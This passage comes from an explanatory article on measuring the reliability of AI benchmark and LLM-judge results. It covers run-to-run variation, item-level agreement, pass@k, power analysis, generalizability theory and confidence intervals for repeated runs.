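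The last two rows show why a share of "unstable items" can't be interpreted without the number of runs. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models' answers with a fixed opponent's on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, making each comparison ten times at temperature 0. Its verdict changed at least once on 12.5 percent of the comparisons, but two runs disagreed on only 4.9 percent.

Repeating a judgement and taking the majority helps most when the judge has a clear preference. If a judge gives its usual verdict 80 percent of the time, the majority of three runs matches that verdict 90 percent of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matches it 99 percent of the time. If it gives its usual verdict only 60 percent of the time, those figures fall to 65 and 75 percent. Yagubyan found the same pattern in the real verdicts. On average, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 runs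 95 percent of the time, but for the less stable half of the tasks even 50 runs were too few.

### Stable totals over unstable items

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks in each of two runs. Its score is stable, but in the second run it solved ten tasks it had failed in the first and failed ten it had solved.

| | Second run: solved | Second run: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: solved | 60 | 10 | 70 |
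| First run: failed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. The identical totals are also partly luck. If each of the 20 changed tasks was equally likely to change in either direction, the two totals would match only 18 percent of the time and would typically differ by about 4.5 points.

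In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five identical runs of one agent had an average total score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But the agent passed 15 of the 32 test situations in all five runs, failed one in all five, and got mixed results on the other 16. Fleiss' kappa across the runs therefore can't be higher than 0.59, whatever the exact split on those 16.

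A reader can estimate item-level consistency from the totals alone if each task is pass or fail and the tasks vary independently:

kappa ≈ 1 − N × SD² / (p × (1 − p))

Here N is the number of tasks, SD is the standard deviation of the score between runs, as a fraction, and p is the average score. For a 500-task benchmark with an average of 34.4 percent and an SD of 1.5 points, this gives 1 − 500 × 0.015² / (0.344 × 0.656) = 0.50. The result is rough when the SD comes from a few runs, but it still shows that a score can stay within a couple of points while the list of solved tasks changes a great deal.

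A stable total score is enough for comparing average scores. Consistency on each item matters if someone uses the results to say which tasks an agent can do, or if the agent has to succeed every time.

### Run-to-run variation in agent benchmarks

The 500-task figures come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They ran three openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software problems and automated tests check the result. They tested each model with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any configuration. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and because an agent takes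 many steps, a tiny early difference can lead to a different solution.

They also report two measures that separate occasional from dependable success. For a task that the agent solved in c of m runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a. The first formula gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second gives the chance that all k succeed. One configuration solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run, 52.9 percent in at least one of five runs, and 15.5 percent in all five.

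Other 2026 benchmarks show how much the variation depends on the agent and the tasks:

- **Very consistent.** *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra with five different seeds on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The score was identical in all five runs on 48 tasks. The agent fully solved 42 tasks every time, two in four runs and six never, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. This is high agreement on a set that includes both successes and failures, so it carries real information.
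- **Mixed.** In a task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, so the most repeatable result came from a model that failed every time.
- **Very noisy.** *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build or improve other agents. The team evaluated the same unmodified starter agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation ran from 4.5 points to 20.8.

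The last figure, a standard deviation of 20.8 points, is worth checking. For N independent pass-or-fail tasks, run-to-run variation is largest when every task is a coin flip, which gives a standard deviation of 50/√N points. A value of 20.8 would therefore require about six tasks or fewer, unless something such as a software failure affected many tasks at once. With that much variation, a ten-point improvement on that benchmark would be no evidence that a coding agent had made the starter better. *AgentSWE* also repeats the building step in other parts of the study, because scores can vary between separately built agents, and re-evaluating one agent can't show that variation.

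*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of the SWE-bench Verified data, according to which about 9 runs can detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 a gain of 1 point. The usual formula for comparing two averages, with a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain, gives nearly the same numbers:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gain²

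If an agent's score has an SD of 1.5 points across runs, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 35. A paper that reports a 2-point improvement from one run of each agent therefore provides little evidence for it.

### When the subjects are models

Many papers support a benchmark by correlating several models' scores across two runs, or with their scores on another benchmark. A wide range of ability among the models raises this correlation, as a wide range among items also does. With only a few models, the correlation can be high even when the scores are very noisy. Suppose five models have true scores of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and another five have true scores of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54. The table gives the expected reliability for each group at different amounts of noise per run.

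| Standard deviation of the noise | Five very different models | Five similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.998 | 0.71 |
| 3 points | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 5 points | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 10 points | 0.85 | 0.02 |

With five very different models, the test-retest correlation stays above 0.95 even if every score is typically off by five points. Comparing very different models also inflates correlations between benchmarks. Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so tests of quite different skills correlate strongly across a wide range of models. A correlation of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that one test can replace the other.

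*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how well coding agents speed up software, ran eight agents three times and reported all the scores. Pearson's r between the first and third rounds is 0.93, but it falls to 0.79 without the best and worst agents. Even with the correlation at 0.93, one agent's score dropped from 19.3 to 14.2. The paper itself reports each agent's standard deviation, which ranges from 0.6 to 3.9 points and is more useful than the correlation.

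A benchmark can also become unreliable for the best models while its overall coefficient remains high. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives a formula for reliability at one level of ability:

reliability = 1 − 1 / (I × V)

Reliability can be estimated as 1 − 1/(V × I), where V is the variance of ability between models on the log-odds scale and I is the test information. I is the sum of P × (1 − P) over all questions, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. With 100 questions and V = 1, if a model has a 50 percent chance on each question, I is 25 and the reliability is 0.96. At 95 percent, I is 4.75 and the reliability is 0.79. At 99 percent, I is about 1 and the reliability is essentially zero, because the models make too few errors to separate one strong model from another.

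A reviewer can ask for the scores themselves, a plot of one run against the other, and the correlation among models of similar ability.

### Splitting the variance among items, judges and runs

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, separates the sources of change that a single retest coefficient lumps together, and then predicts how reliable a different design would be. In the Stanford chapter's version, for models that answer n_i questions and receive scores from n_r judges:

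error variance = model-by-question / n_i + model-by-judge / n_r + remainder / (n_i × n_r)

reliability = model variance / (model variance + error variance)

The model-by-question term is large if models do well on different questions, and the model-by-judge term is large if judges favour different models. Suppose the variances, in squared points, are 100 for real differences between models, 600 for model-by-question, 10 for model-by-judge and 1,000 for the remainder.

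| Design | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 judge | 6 + 10 + 10 = 26 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 judge | 0.6 + 10 + 1 = 11.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 questions, 4 judges | 6 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 11 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 questions, 4 judges | 0.6 + 2.5 + 0.25 = 3.35 | 0.97 |

With one judge, no number of questions can raise the reliability above 100 / 110 = 0.91. Rerunning that judge doesn't help either, since it favours the same models each time. In Ayyagari's data, disagreement between judges is much larger than disagreement between runs. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge had an average tau of 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the judge. Two different judges had a tau of 0.42 to 0.87, although part of the disagreement may come from answers cut off by a length limit.

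Measuring test-retest reliability requires repeated runs. If each model answers each question only once, evaluators can't tell whether a surprising success was luck or a real strength on that question. With several answers per question, they can separate the two, because luck varies between runs while the model's strength stays the same.

### Intervals for repeated runs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance on this in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's expected score on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. The agent that scored 34.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified shows the difference. By the estimate above, about half of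 the variance in its results is between tasks and half is within them.

| Runs per task | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |

More runs make the score on these tasks very precise, but the standard error for similar tasks in general can't fall below 1.5 points without new tasks. An analyst who treated the ten runs as 5,000 independent results would get a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too large for the score on these tasks and less than half the correct value for similar tasks in general.

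Keller and colleagues estimate the two parts with generalized linear mixed models, which are regression models with separate random terms for factors such as question and subject area. They applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent: answering questions about small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, while the logic questions differed less from one another in difficulty, so chance affected the two averages by different amounts. Mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, but they often give narrower intervals when the assumptions hold.

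A bootstrap can also account for variation between repeated judge runs. To compare two models, Ayyagari draws prompts at random with replacement, uses the same prompts for both models, and picks one of the ten judge runs for each prompt. Ayyagari repeats this 20,000 times and treats two neighbours in the ranking as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked model stays ahead in fewer than 95 percent of the repetitions.

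With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, the same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. Yet six of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking were indistinguishable, and the count stayed at six after Ayyagari averaged out the judge's inconsistency. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never changed a verdict, seven of the nine pairs were unresolved. The main source of uncertainty was the choice of 500 prompts, which rerunning the evaluation on the same prompts cannot reveal.
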